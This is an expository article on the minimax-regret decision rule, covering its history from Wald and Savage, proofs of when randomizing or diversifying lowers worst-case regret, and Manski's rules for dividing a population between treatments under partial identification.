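# Randomization and diversification under the minimax-regret decision rule

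## Regret, the minimax-regret rule and two kinds of mixture

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing among actions when the decision maker does not know which of several possible truths holds and has no probabilities for them. For each action, she works out how far it could fall short of the best choice available, then takes the action whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. The rule grew out of mathematical statistics around 1950. Economists now use it to study medical treatment and public policy, and some researchers have applied it to AI agents that are unsure which objective to pursue.

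The minimax-regret rule often favours a mixture of actions over any single action. The mixture can mean splitting many cases between two actions or tossing a coin to decide one case. The algebra is the same for both, so it is easy to overlook how different they are.

### One table, three rules

A *state* is one of the possibilities that the decision maker cannot tell apart, such as one possible value of a treatment's effect. *Welfare*, written W(a, s), is a number that measures how good the result is when she takes action a and the true state is s. A *pure action* is a single action taken for certain and in every case.

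Suppose a doctor has two treatments for a disease. The standard one, A, gives a patient 50 months of good health. Treatment B is new, and the evidence does not show whether it is weak (30 months) or strong (80 months). For simplicity, assume every patient responds in the same way.

| Welfare in months | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 50 | 50 |
| Treatment B | 30 | 80 |
| Best available | 50 | 80 |

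*Regret* is the welfare of the best available action in a given state minus the welfare of the action taken:

R(a, s) = (max over b of W(b, s)) − W(a, s)

Subtracting each entry from the best figure in its column gives the regret table.

| Regret in months | B is weak | B is strong | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Treatment B | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Regret in this sense involves no emotion. If the doctor prescribed A and B was strong, her regret is 30, even if she never finds out that B was strong.

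Three rules now give her advice, and they do not agree.

Under *maximin*, she chooses the action whose lowest welfare across all states is highest, that is, the action that maximizes (min over s of W(a, s)). The lowest welfare is 50 for A and 30 for B, so she prescribes A.

Under *minimax regret*, she chooses a to minimize the largest regret, max over s of R(a, s). The largest regret is 30 for A and 20 for B, so she prescribes B.

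To use *expected-welfare maximization*, she also needs a probability p(s) for every state. She then chooses the action a that maximizes the sum over s of p(s) × W(a, s). If p is the probability that B is strong, the expected welfare is 50 for A and 30 + 50p for B, so she prescribes B when p is above 0.4 and A when it is below.

The first two rules choose differently because they depend on different numbers. Under maximin, the 80 in the table does not affect the choice, and the doctor would still prescribe A if a strong B gave 8,000 months. Under minimax regret, she compares two possible mistakes: missing a strong B (30 months lost) and prescribing a weak one (20 months lost). With only two pure actions and two states, this leads to the same choice as giving each state a probability of one half, but the agreement does not generally hold in larger tables.

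The doctor may not know the probability p. Luce and Raiffa, in their 1957 textbook, sorted decisions into those made under certainty, under risk and under uncertainty. Under risk the probabilities are known, and minimax regret is meant for cases where they are not. *Ambiguity* here means uncertainty about states to which the decision maker assigns no single probability distribution. Terms vary considerably between fields. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) traces "ambiguity" to Daniel Ellsberg's work of 1961 and lists it alongside "Knightian uncertainty", used by macroeconomists, and "deep uncertainty", used by climate scientists.

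A bigger trial often would not remove ambiguity. Manski gives the example of missing outcomes. If researchers lose track of some patients and don't know why, enlarging the sample adds more missing outcomes along with the new observations, and the average outcome stays uncertain however many patients they enrol. Scientists usually respond by accepting one hypothesis that fits the data and acting on it. Manski objects that a decision maker need not accept any of these hypotheses. She can keep every hypothesis that the evidence allows and choose the action with the smallest maximum distance from optimality, which is the minimax-regret rule.

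### Where the rule came from

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed the framework, outlining it in 1939 and setting it out in full in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950). He treated a statistical problem as a choice among decisions whose merits depend on an unknown probability distribution. Each pairing of a decision with a possible distribution has a loss, which is zero when the decision is correct. Wald used "risk" to mean the expected loss plus the expected cost of gathering data, which differs from Luce and Raiffa's use of the word. A minimax solution minimizes the largest risk over all the distributions that might be true.

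Wald thought this reasonable when the experimenter has no prior distribution, meaning no probabilities over the possible states. He compared the problem to a two-person game in which Nature picks the state, the experimenter picks the decision, and one side gains what the other loses. He conceded that Nature hardly wants the experimenter to do badly, and claimed only that it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did.

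Later writers also attach Wald's name to maximin. Both attributions make sense, because minimizing the largest loss is maximin when loss is the negative of welfare and minimax regret when loss is the shortfall from the best action in each state.

Leonard Savage, who had worked alongside Wald during the war, made the shortfall explicit in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), an article that began as a review of Wald's book. Giocoli (2011) reconstructs its argument in *From Wald to Savage*. Savage replaced Wald's technical apparatus with acts, consequences and states of the world, and his first example was whether to carry an umbrella. He then defined the loss of an act in a state as the most any act could have earned in that state minus what this act earned, which is the formula for regret given above. He presented the resulting rule as Wald's own, and as one the theory "tentatively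 proposes".

Savage's article gave the minimax-regret rule its modern form, but he did not endorse the rule. According to Giocoli, he first defended it for use by groups and then criticized it. Savage held that a single person always has some probabilistic beliefs about the states, so she can maximize expected welfare and has no use for minimax. The members of a group that must act together, however, may hold different beliefs, and nothing settles whose should count. Three years after the article, he published the theory of subjective expected utility, which became the standard account of rational choice in economics and in which minimax regret plays no part for the individual.

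Rather than argue for one criterion, the mathematician John Milnor made an axiomatic study of several in *Games Against Nature* (1951). He listed properties that a decision rule might have and worked out which rules satisfy which of them. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts that the economist Leonid Hurwicz had characterized a criterion of his own with axioms before Milnor's paper appeared, and that he credited those axioms to a discussion paper by Herman Chernoff.

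The treatment example shows why the axioms matter. Add a treatment C that gives 65 months if B is weak and 0 months if B is strong. The best available welfare in the first column rises from 50 to 65, which adds 15 to the regrets of A and B in that column. The largest regret is now 30 for A, 35 for B and 80 for C. The doctor preferred B to A before C was added, but she now prescribes A, even though she would not use C. Adding C could not reverse her ranking of A and B if she used maximin or maximized expected welfare with fixed probabilities. Anyone who holds that a preference between two options should not depend on a rejected third has a reason to give up minimax regret. Its defenders have to reply that regret measures distance from the best available option, which can change when a new option is added.

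### Dividing patients and tossing coins

So far the doctor has had only pure actions. Wald's 1939 outline likewise covered only rules without any chance element, but in his 1950 book the experimenter may choose a probability distribution over decisions and leave the selection to what Wald called a "chance mechanism". Savage noticed that randomization set Wald's theory apart from the theory of personal probability he admired. In a 1949 abstract, which Giocoli quotes, he complained that Bruno de Finetti's account of personal probability neither predicted nor required deliberate randomization, although randomization was central to modern statistics.

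Someone who assigns probabilities to the states and maximizes expected welfare gains nothing by randomizing. If the doctor thinks B has a 50% chance of being strong, the expected welfare is 50 months for A and 55 for B. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives 52.5. A mixture's expected welfare is always an average of the expected welfares of its parts, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. But a mixture's largest regret can be smaller than that of either A or B, because A and B have their largest regrets in different states.

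A planner gives each treatment to half of her thousand patients. If B is weak, 500 patients get 50 months and 500 get 30, for an average of 40. If B is strong, the average is 65. Her regret per patient is 10 in the first state and 15 in the second. Her largest regret is therefore 15, lower than the 20 she would risk by giving everyone B. The general conditions under which mixing lowers the largest regret require proof. These averages actually occur, since the patients' months would total 40,000 in the first state or 65,000 in the second.

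In this example, a doctor with one patient must give him one treatment or the other, so the closest she can come to an even split is to toss a fair coin. If B is weak, the patient gets either 50 months or 30. The average is again 40, but this time it is an expectation, and neither outcome of the toss gives him 40 months.

The planner uses *diversification*, which means dividing many similar cases among several actions in fixed shares. The doctor uses *randomization*, which means drawing one action by chance for a single decision. *Mixture* covers both. A planner can also randomize, by tossing one coin and giving all thousand patients whichever treatment it selects, so the number of patients alone does not distinguish the two methods. If she tossed a separate coin for each patient, she would come close to diversification. The number receiving B would typically be within about 16 of 500, and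 average welfare in the strong state would differ from 65 by only about half a month.

Theorists write all of these with a single number δ between 0 and 1. It stands for the share of patients who get B or for the probability that one patient gets it, and the welfare of the mixture is

W(δ, s) = (1 − δ) × W(A, s) + δ × W(B, s)

The shared notation rests on the assumption that welfare is linear in δ, meaning that each extra percentage point of B changes welfare by the same amount, whatever the current share. For diversification, this requires that one patient's treatment has no effect on another's outcome and that the planner cares only about total welfare. Vaccination violates the first condition because vaccinating half of a town may also substantially protect the other half. The second condition fails if the planner objects to unequal outcomes among patients.

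For randomization, linearity requires a welfare scale whose expected values match how the decision maker ranks gambles. A patient who prefers 40 months for certain to an even chance of 30 or 50 does not rank gambles by expected months, so the formula would apply to him only if welfare were measured on some other scale. Linearity can hold for randomization and fail for diversification, or the reverse, so a theorem about δ does not automatically cover both.

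Even where linearity holds in both, the two mixtures still differ once the random draw has been made. *Ex ante evaluation* uses the expected regret of the draw in each state, before it is made, while *ex post evaluation* uses the regret of the drawn action in each state.

| Regret in months | B is weak | B is strong | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner who gives half the patients each treatment | 10 | 15 | 15 |
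| Doctor with a fair coin, before the toss | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Doctor after the coin selects A | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Doctor after the coin selects B | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The planner's largest regret is still 15 after every patient has been treated. The doctor's is 15 only until she tosses the coin, and then it is 20 or 30, exactly as it would have been without a coin. Half the time the coin selects A, which she had rejected because it might deprive her patient of 30 months, and it still might. Decision theorists disagree about whether the toss has nevertheless protected her against anything. The difficulty is explaining why she should follow the coin if the action it selects was unacceptable before the toss.

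## Mathematical proof: when mixing actions lowers worst-case regret

The planner in the treatment example cut her largest regret from 20 months to 15 by giving each treatment to half of her patients. Giving B to 60% of them would have cut it further, to 12 months per patient. Her regret would then be the same in both states, and any other division would raise it above 12 in one of them. The 60% comes from a short calculation that works for any choice between two actions.

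### The best share for two actions

Let a be the largest regret of always choosing A, and b the largest regret of always choosing B. Suppose both are positive, which means each action is strictly better than the other in some state.

In any given state, at least one of the two actions is the best available and has no regret. A mixture with share δ on B therefore has regret (1 − δ) × R(A, s) where B is better and δ × R(B, s) where A is better. The first is at most (1 − δ)a and the second at most δb, so the mixture's worst-case regret is

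max{(1 − δ)a, δb}

As δ rises from 0 to 1, the first term falls from a to 0 and the second climbs from 0 to b. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Solving (1 − δ)a = δb gives

δ = a/(a + b), with worst-case regret ab/(a + b)

The worst-case regret is ab/(a + b). This is less than both a and b, because b/(a + b) and a/(a + b) are both less than 1. When neither of two actions is at least as good as the other in every state, some mixture has a lower worst-case regret than either.

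In the example used through the rest of the argument, action A yields welfare of 0.5 for certain, and action B yields between 0.2 and 0.9, with each value in that range being a state. A's regret is largest when B yields 0.9, so a = 0.4. B's regret is largest when it yields 0.2, so b = 0.3. The best share on B is 0.4/0.7, or 4/7, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.12/0.7, or about 0.171, compared with 0.3 for B alone, the better of the two pure actions.

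| Share on B | Regret if B yields 0.9 | Regret if B yields 0.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1/4 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.3 |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 4/7 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| 3/4 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The exact share is not critical, since any share on B above one quarter and below one improves on B alone. Manski uses the same formula to divide a population between two treatments, with a and b computed from bounds on the treatments' average outcomes.

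Adding mixtures does not change the regrets of the existing actions, unlike adding a third treatment, which changed the doctor's regrets earlier. In every state, a mixture's welfare is a weighted average of the welfares of its parts, so it never exceeds that of the best pure action, and the benchmark for regret stays the same.

### A game against nature

Wald's two-person game provides a second way to derive 0.171, which also works for larger tables. The decision maker chooses δ and loses an amount equal to her regret, while nature picks the state and may also randomize. Only the two extreme yields can produce the worst case, so let nature choose 0.9 with probability q and 0.2 with probability 1 − q.

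The expected regret is then 0.4q for A and 0.3(1 − q) for B, and the decision maker would choose the action with the lower expected regret. Nature makes that lower figure as high as possible by setting the two equal, which gives q = 3/7 and an expected regret of 1.2/7, again about 0.171. These probabilities, 3/7 on a yield of 0.9 and 4/7 on a yield of 0.2, are the *least favourable prior*, the distribution over states that maximises the lowest achievable expected regret.

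For any mixture and any prior, the mixture's worst-case regret is at least its expected regret under the prior, which is at least the lowest expected regret of any pure action. Every prior therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case regret of every mixture. In the example, the least favourable prior gives a bound of 0.171, and a share of 4/7 attains it. This agreement between the two answers proves that no mixture can do better.

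John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that in any finite regret table, some mixture of actions has a worst-case expected regret equal to the highest floor on expected regret that nature can set by mixing states. Mastin, Jaillet and Chin (2014), in *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty*, derive this equality from linear programming. The decision maker chooses probabilities over actions to minimize a number z, where expected regret must be at most z in every state. Nature chooses probabilities over states to maximize a number w, where the expected regret of every action must be at least w. These linear programs are duals of each other, so their optimal values are equal.

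As the doctor's case showed, a Bayesian, who assigns probabilities to the states and maximizes expected welfare, never strictly gains by mixing when welfare is linear in δ. Under the least favourable prior, she is indifferent between A, B and every mixture of them, because B's expected welfare is 3/7 × 0.9 + 4/7 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as A's.

A decision maker who maximizes expected welfare would choose the same action if she minimized expected regret. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2016), in *A double oracle approach to minmax regret optimization problems with interval data*, use the fact that an action's expected regret equals the expected value of the best available result minus the expected value of the action. The first term is the same for every action, so the action with the lowest expected regret also has the highest expected welfare. Regret and welfare therefore lead to different choices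 only when the decision maker looks at the worst state instead of an average.

So the prior alone does not determine the share on B, which must be 4/7 for nature to gain nothing by switching to a single yield. At any smaller share, nature could increase expected regret by choosing a yield of 0.9 for certain, and at any larger share by choosing 0.2.

The least favourable prior is also not a forecast. Suppose new research raises the top of B's range from 0.9 to 1.3. Then a doubles to 0.8, and the best share on B rises from 4/7 to 8/11. But the least favourable probability of the top yield falls from 3/7 to 3/11. B now beats A by more at the top yield, so a smaller probability of that yield is enough to make A and B equally attractive.

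The order of moves also matters. In the conventional game described by Mastin and colleagues, the opponent sees the chosen action and then picks the state. In their randomized version, the opponent knows the decision maker's probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the opponent could see the result before picking the state, the largest regret would go back to 0.4 or 0.3, as the doctor's went back to 30 or 20. For a single random draw, the proof therefore covers only regret evaluated ex ante, before the result is known.

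### When mixing cannot help

With three or more actions, one of them may be such a good compromise that no mixture improves on it. There is an exact condition for this in any problem with finitely many actions and states. Let M be a pure action with the smallest largest regret, call that regret r, and call the states in which M's regret equals r its worst states. An action is *Bayes-optimal* for a prior if no other action has higher expected welfare under it. Then:

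*No mixture has worst-case regret below r exactly when M is Bayes-optimal for some prior that puts all its probability on M's worst states.*

Suppose first that such a prior exists. M's regret is r in every state that the prior gives positive probability, so its expected regret is r. Since M is Bayes-optimal, no other action has a lower expected regret. Every mixture of actions therefore has an expected regret of at least r under this prior, so its worst-case regret is also at least r.

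Now suppose that no mixture has a worst-case regret below r. By the minimax theorem, there is a prior under which every pure action, including M, has an expected regret of at least r. M's regret never exceeds r, so its expected regret is exactly r, and the prior must put all its probability on the states where M's regret is r. No other action has a lower expected regret, so M is Bayes-optimal for this prior, which completes the proof.

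An equivalent test is often easier to apply. Mixing helps exactly when some other action or mixture has regret below r in all of M's worst states. Shifting a little weight from M to that alternative lowers regret in those states, and if the shift is small enough, regret stays below r in every other state. So mixing always helps when M has a single worst state and r is positive, because the best action in that state has zero regret there.

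In the running example, B's regret is highest only when the yield is 0.2, and A is the better choice under a prior that puts all its probability on that yield. B therefore fails the condition, so mixing in some of A lowers worst-case regret.

For a case where mixing does not help, consider three actions and two states.

| Regret | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action L | 0 | 5 | 5 |
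| Action R | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Action M | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If L and R were the only options, the decision maker would mix them equally and have a worst-case regret of 2.5. Choosing M lowers this to 1, and no mixture does better. Under a prior of one half on each state, the expected regret is 1 for M and 2.5 for L and R. Both states are worst states for M, so the condition holds.

A direct check gives the same answer. If M has probability m in the mixture, the mixture's regrets in the two states add up to 2m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 3m, which is at least 2. The larger of the two regrets is at least half of that sum, so it is at least 1, and it can equal 1 only when m = 1.

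The least favourable prior in this table is not unique. Any prior that gives State 1 a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 makes M Bayes-optimal and sets the same lower bound on worst-case regret.

If M had a regret of 3 in both states, it would still be the best pure action, but an equal mixture of L and R would beat it, with an expected regret of 2.5 in each state. On a graph of regret in State 1 against regret in State 2, the mixtures of L and R form a straight line from (0, 5) to (5, 0), with its midpoint at (2.5, 2.5). If M lies on the diagonal at or below that midpoint, mixing can't lower worst-case regret.

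M's two regrets must also be equal. If they were 1 and 2, M would have only one worst state, and giving R a probability of 1/6 would lower the largest regret from 2 to about 1.67. Two regrets in a table of arbitrary numbers are rarely exactly equal, so mixing can usually lower the largest regret below that of the best pure action. The reduction can be tiny, though. If M's regrets were 1 and 1.01, the best mixture would lower the largest regret by only about 0.002.

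Equality is no coincidence when the decision maker can design the compromise herself. Suppose a planner can divide her cases in any ratio, and each division counts as a pure action. In the running example, assigning 4/7 of the cases to B gives a regret of 0.171 at both extreme yields and is Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior, so choosing between divisions at random cannot lower her worst-case regret. For the same reason, an AI agent that is unsure of its objective may not need to choose a policy at random if it has a compromise policy.

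### Using the condition to check statistical rules

When the decision maker has sample data, a pure action becomes a rule that assigns an action to each possible set of data. Econometricians often find minimax-regret rules by guessing a pair of strategies, one for the decision maker and one for nature, and then verifying that neither side can gain by changing its own (Qiu and Stoye 2026, *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*). A verified pair also limits the search for other solutions, because every minimax-regret rule must be a best reply to nature's strategy in that pair.

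*Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives a proof of this kind for a rule that treats everyone if an estimate reaches a certain threshold and no one otherwise. The proof constructs a prior for which the rule is Bayes-optimal, then shows that the rule's expected regret under that prior equals its worst-case regret. As with M, randomizing therefore cannot lower worst-case regret.

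In such problems, mixing may serve only to break ties. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) restates a result that Jörg Stoye published in 2009 for a choice between two treatments. The optimal rule picks the treatment with the better sample results and splits evenly between the two only when the data are exactly balanced. Stoye's proof uses a prior that gives equal probability to two mirror-image states, one favouring each treatment. For a trial with J treatments, *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) shows that some least favourable prior needs at most J states, and that the best reply to it randomizes only to break ties. Sampling error helps to explain why randomization can be unnecessary here, because it leaves even a pure rule's choice of treatment uncertain when nature picks the state.

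### How much there is to gain

With two actions, the best mixture can at most halve the worst-case regret of the better pure action, and it does so when a = b. Mixing helps little when a and b are very different. For example, if a is ten times b, the best mixture lowers the worst-case regret from b to about 0.91b. In the running example, it lowers it from 0.3 to 0.171, or by 43%.

Mastin and colleagues prove that with k states, mixing can reduce the smallest worst-case regret by at most a factor of k. If each state has probability 1/k, a Bayes-optimal action has an expected regret of at least 1/k of its largest regret, because the largest regret is one of the k terms in the average and the others are not negative. This expected regret is a lower bound on the worst-case regret of any mixture, so no mixture can have a worst-case regret below 1/k of the best pure action's.

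Their example shows that the limit can be reached. Someone must buy one of k items. One costs 1 and the rest are free, but she does not know which one is expensive. Choosing any item for certain has a worst-case regret of 1, while choosing each item with equal probability has an expected regret of 1/k in every state.

This limit gives no bound when there are infinitely many states, as in the running example, but the number of actions also sets a limit. In a mixture of J actions, at least one action has a probability of 1/J or more. That action's regret in any state is at most J times the mixture's, so mixing divides worst-case regret by at most J.

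The structure of a problem can tighten the limit further. Gilbert and Spanjaard study route planning where each road's cost can lie anywhere in its own interval, independently of the others. Mixing can at most halve the lowest worst-case regret that a single route can achieve, however many roads and routes there are. The proof uses the route that is cheapest when every cost is at its midpoint. If that route's worst state and the opposite state, where each road's cost is at the other end of its interval, each have probability one half, the average costs are the midpoints. The route is then Bayes-optimal, and its expected regret is at least half its largest regret. No mix has lower expected regret, so no mix can have worst-case regret below that half.

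Mixing can also make the best choice easier to compute. For many standard problems, including shortest routes, finding the best pure action under minimax regret is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Mastin and colleagues show that if the ordinary problem with known costs has a fast algorithm, so does the version with mixtures, both for a finite list of states and for a separate interval for each cost. Gilbert and Spanjaard use the value of the mixed game as a lower bound in their search for the best single route.

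### Maximin and bets that pay in opposite states

Someone who uses maximin would choose A alone in the running example, because the lowest welfare of a mixture with share δ on B is 0.5 − 0.3δ, which is largest at δ = 0. The condition proved above also applies to maximin, with the negative of welfare in place of regret. A yields 0.5 in every state, so every state is a worst state for A, and A is Bayes-optimal for a prior that puts probability 1 on B yielding 0.2.

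People who don't care about regret can also have a reason to mix. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues discuss a table from Luce and Raiffa's textbook in which two bets pay in opposite states (*Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, 2013).

| Welfare | State 1 | State 2 | Lowest welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second bet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mixture | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

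Under maximin she strictly prefers the equal mixture to either bet. Someone who uses minimax regret does too, because the best available welfare is 1 in both states, so regret is 1 minus welfare. With a = b = 1, the formula gives a share of one half and a worst-case regret of one half.

The two examples differ in whether the actions share a worst state. In the running example, a yield of 0.2 is a worst state for both A and B, so the lowest welfare of a mixture is the average of the lowest welfares of its parts, which cannot exceed the larger of them. The two bets have no worst state in common, so each does well where the other does badly. When there are two actions and neither is at least as good as the other in every state, they never share a worst state in terms of regret, because in each state at least one of them has zero regret. Under maximin, whether they share a worst state depends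 on the table.

Battigalli and colleagues connect the two bets to an urn that holds 100 black and white balls in unknown proportion, so a bet on either colour has an unknown chance of winning. In 1961 Howard Raiffa proposed tossing a fair coin and betting on white if it lands heads and black if tails. Whichever colour is drawn, the chance of having bet on it is one half.

In 1989, David Schmeidler formalized a preference for such mixtures as an axiom called *uncertainty aversion*. Under this axiom, a decision maker who is indifferent between two options must like an equal mixture of them at least as much as either. Maximin satisfies the axiom, as do several rules that use a set of priors. Minimax regret also satisfies it as long as the available options stay fixed, because the largest regret of a mixture cannot exceed the average of the largest regrets of its parts. A Bayesian with linear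 welfare satisfies it too, but only because she is indifferent between the mixture and either option.

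## Econometric theory with known bounds: dividing a population between treatments

The running example takes as given that B yields between 0.2 and 0.9, but a health planner has to get such a range from data. Charles Manski, an econometrician at Northwestern University, has studied both what range the data support and how to divide a population between treatments given that range.

### How missing outcomes lead to bounds

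Suppose researchers give treatment B to a large random sample of patients. They lose touch with 20% of them for unknown reasons, and 60% of the rest recover. B's recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 if none of the lost patients recovered, and 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68 if all of them did. The true rate could be anywhere in between, and a larger sample would not narrow the range.

Econometricians call this *partial identification*, meaning that even unlimited data of the available kind can only put bounds on the quantity of interest. Many researchers avoid it by assuming that the lost patients recovered at the same rate as the others, which gives a single figure of 0.6. Manski objects that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized trial. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys with missing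 answers, but Cochran later played it down because the possible errors were too large for the calculation to be useful. A planner can still reach a decision from a wide range, given a rule for using it.

Comparisons between treatments have missing outcomes even when every patient returns for follow-up, because nobody observes how a patient who took A would have done on B. Suppose hospital records show that 40% of patients took B and 70% of them recovered, while the other 60% took A and 60% of them recovered. The doctors chose the treatments for reasons the records do not show. If everyone had taken B, the patients who actually took it would contribute 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to the recovery rate, and the others could add anything from 0 to 0.6. The same reasoning gives the range for A.

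| Recovery rate | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| If everyone took A | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| If everyone took B | 0.28 | 0.88 |

Patients on B recovered more often, but the doctors may have given B to people who would have recovered anyway. Without an assumption about that, we cannot tell from the records which treatment is better.

### The share for each treatment

Let A's mean outcome lie in [L_A, U_A] and B's in [L_B, U_B], and suppose that every combination of values from the two ranges is possible. A's largest regret is then U_B − L_A, and B's is U_A − L_B. Putting these into the formula a/(a + b) gives the share that Manski assigns to B:

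δ = (U_B − L_A)/[(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

The formula applies when both differences are positive, so that either treatment could be the better one. A planner who has to treat everyone alike would choose A if U_B − L_A is the smaller difference and B if it is the larger. (Manski's 2026 paper prints the same inequality for both choices; the one for B should be reversed.)

For the hospital records, the differences are 0.52 and 0.48, so the planner gives B to 52% of future patients. Her worst-case regret is about 0.25, compared with 0.48 if everyone got B.

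The two differences add up to 1, as they do for any records of this kind with outcomes between 0 and 1. The share on B is therefore 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4, which is the fraction of patients who took B and recovered plus the fraction who took A and did not. It equals 1 only if every patient on B recovered and no patient on A did. Manski (2005) reports in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* that when nobody knows how the patients in a study came to receive their treatments, the planner treats everyone alike only if one treatment is at least as good as the other in every state and better in some. He published this general result in full in 2007.

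This rule's advice can seem odd. If nine in ten patients took B, and 10% of patients on each treatment recovered, the planner would give B a share of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. She moves most patients to A because so few people have tried it that A might have cured nearly everyone who took B. Anyone who finds that possibility absurd would need to exclude it with an assumption before applying the rule.

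The bounds also overstate regret if the two outcomes move together. Suppose each treatment's recovery rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, which would lead to an even split. If the planner also knows that B is at most 0.15 better than A and at most 0.05 worse, one rate can't be 0.7 while the other is 0.3. The more general formula in Manski's lecture slides, CeMMAP's *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023), uses the largest amount by which each treatment could outperform the other. With this formula, B's share is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05), or 75%.

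### What an assumption can settle

The doctors' unrecorded reasons are an example of *unobserved confounding*, meaning hidden differences between the people who took each treatment. The planner may be willing to limit how much these differences matter by assuming that patients who did not take a treatment would have recovered on it at a rate within d of the rate among those who did. Given the hospital records, B's advantage over A then lies between 0.1 − d and 0.1 + d.

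If d is 0.1 or less, B cannot be worse than A, and she gives it to everyone. If d is 0.2, B could be 0.3 better or 0.1 worse, and she gives it to 75% of the population. If d is 0.3, B's share is 67%. So she splits the population only when her data and assumptions do not determine the sign of the effect. B's share falls gradually from 100% as d rises above 0.1.

Planners can also narrow a range by combining sources. Manski imagines three clinicians whose records imply that the survival rate under a new treatment is between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If their patients would all respond alike, the rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. If the existing treatment has a survival rate of 0.55, a planner using each clinician's range separately would assign 50%, 12.5% and 90% of patients to the new treatment. A planner using the combined range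 would assign 50%, with a worst-case regret of 0.025, a third of the worst-case regret under the first clinician's range. But if the clinicians see different kinds of patients, the true rate may fall outside the combined range, and the planner's regret could exceed 0.025. Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which states that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

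### An epidemic with one effective treatment

Manski invented a disease called x-pox to show how much the choice of decision rule matters. It has two treatments, A and B. One saves everyone who takes it, the other saves nobody, and no one can take both. Researchers agree that the effective treatment is A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7.

A Bayesian whose welfare is linear in the survival rate gives B to everyone. If welfare is instead the logarithm of the survival rate, she maximizes 0.7 log δ + 0.3 log(1 − δ). Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/δ = 0.3/(1 − δ), so δ = 0.7. She divides the population because the logarithm falls without limit as the survival rate approaches zero, so no chance of saving everyone can outweigh a 30% chance of extinction.

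If a planner assigns a share δ of the population to treatment B and the rest to A, regret with linear welfare is δ if A works and 1 − δ if B works. The larger of the two is smallest at δ = 1/2, where they are equal, so the minimax-regret rule assigns half the population to each treatment.

| Planner | Share on B | Survive if B works | Survive if A works | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
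| Bayesian, linear welfare | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Bayesian, logarithmic welfare | 70% | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Minimax regret | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Taking logarithms does not change the minimax-regret share here, because the two states are mirror images, but the Bayesian's share depends on the shape of the welfare function. Manski says that as the planner he would want welfare to fall without limit as survival approaches zero, and might choose a function more sharply curved than the logarithm, such as −1/s², where s is the survival rate. With that function, a Bayesian would give B to 57% of people.

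The probabilities do not affect the minimax-regret share. If new evidence raised B's probability to 0.99, a planner following the rule would still give A to half the population, and expected survival would be 50% when it could be 99%. This would misuse the rule, which is meant for planners who have no probabilities. A planner who is confident only that B's probability is between 0.6 and 0.8 could treat each probability in that range as a state. B then has the higher expected survival in every state, so with linear welfare she gives it to everyone.

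Manski returned to x-pox in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), this time without the probabilities. The researchers know only that one of the treatments works. An even split saves exactly half the community, while uniform treatment saves everyone or no one. Manski thinks a health agency could reasonably choose either.

Maximin also recommends an even split for x-pox, because the best available survival rate is 100% in both states, as with the two bets on an urn. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin. It does show that a community can diversify when its members individually cannot, since each person takes one treatment and lives or dies. If people chose for themselves at odds of 0.7 to 0.3, all of them would choose B. Only a planner can arrange for some of them to take A. Her split is diversification even if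 she assigns people to treatments at random, because she fixes the fractions in advance.

### Curved welfare, fixed costs and interactions

Until 2005, Manski's results on minimax regret covered only planners who maximize the average outcome. He then proved that the planner also splits the population between two treatments when welfare is any increasing function of the average, provided that each treatment is better in some state and that worst-case regret changes continuously with the share assigned to one of them. As with linear welfare, the best share equalizes the largest regret in states where one treatment is better and the largest regret in states where the other is better. This share is unique and lies strictly between 0 and 1.

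The share depends on the function. In the running example, linear welfare gives B a share of 4/7, or 57%. With logarithmic welfare, the formula for a known A and a B that yields between β₀ and β₁ is

δ = α(β₁ − α)/[α(β₁ − α) + β₁(α − β₀)]

where α is A's yield. For α = 0.5, β₀ = 0.2 and β₁ = 0.9, the share is about 43%. Regret is now a proportional shortfall, and at this share the planner gets about 74% of the best available yield at either extreme.

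A Bayesian with the same logarithmic welfare may or may not split the population. Suppose B yields 0.9 with probability q and 0.2 otherwise. She gives B to nobody if q is at most 3/7, to everyone if q is above about 0.77, and to some people if q is in between. Minimax regret assigns at least some people to B whenever B might be better.

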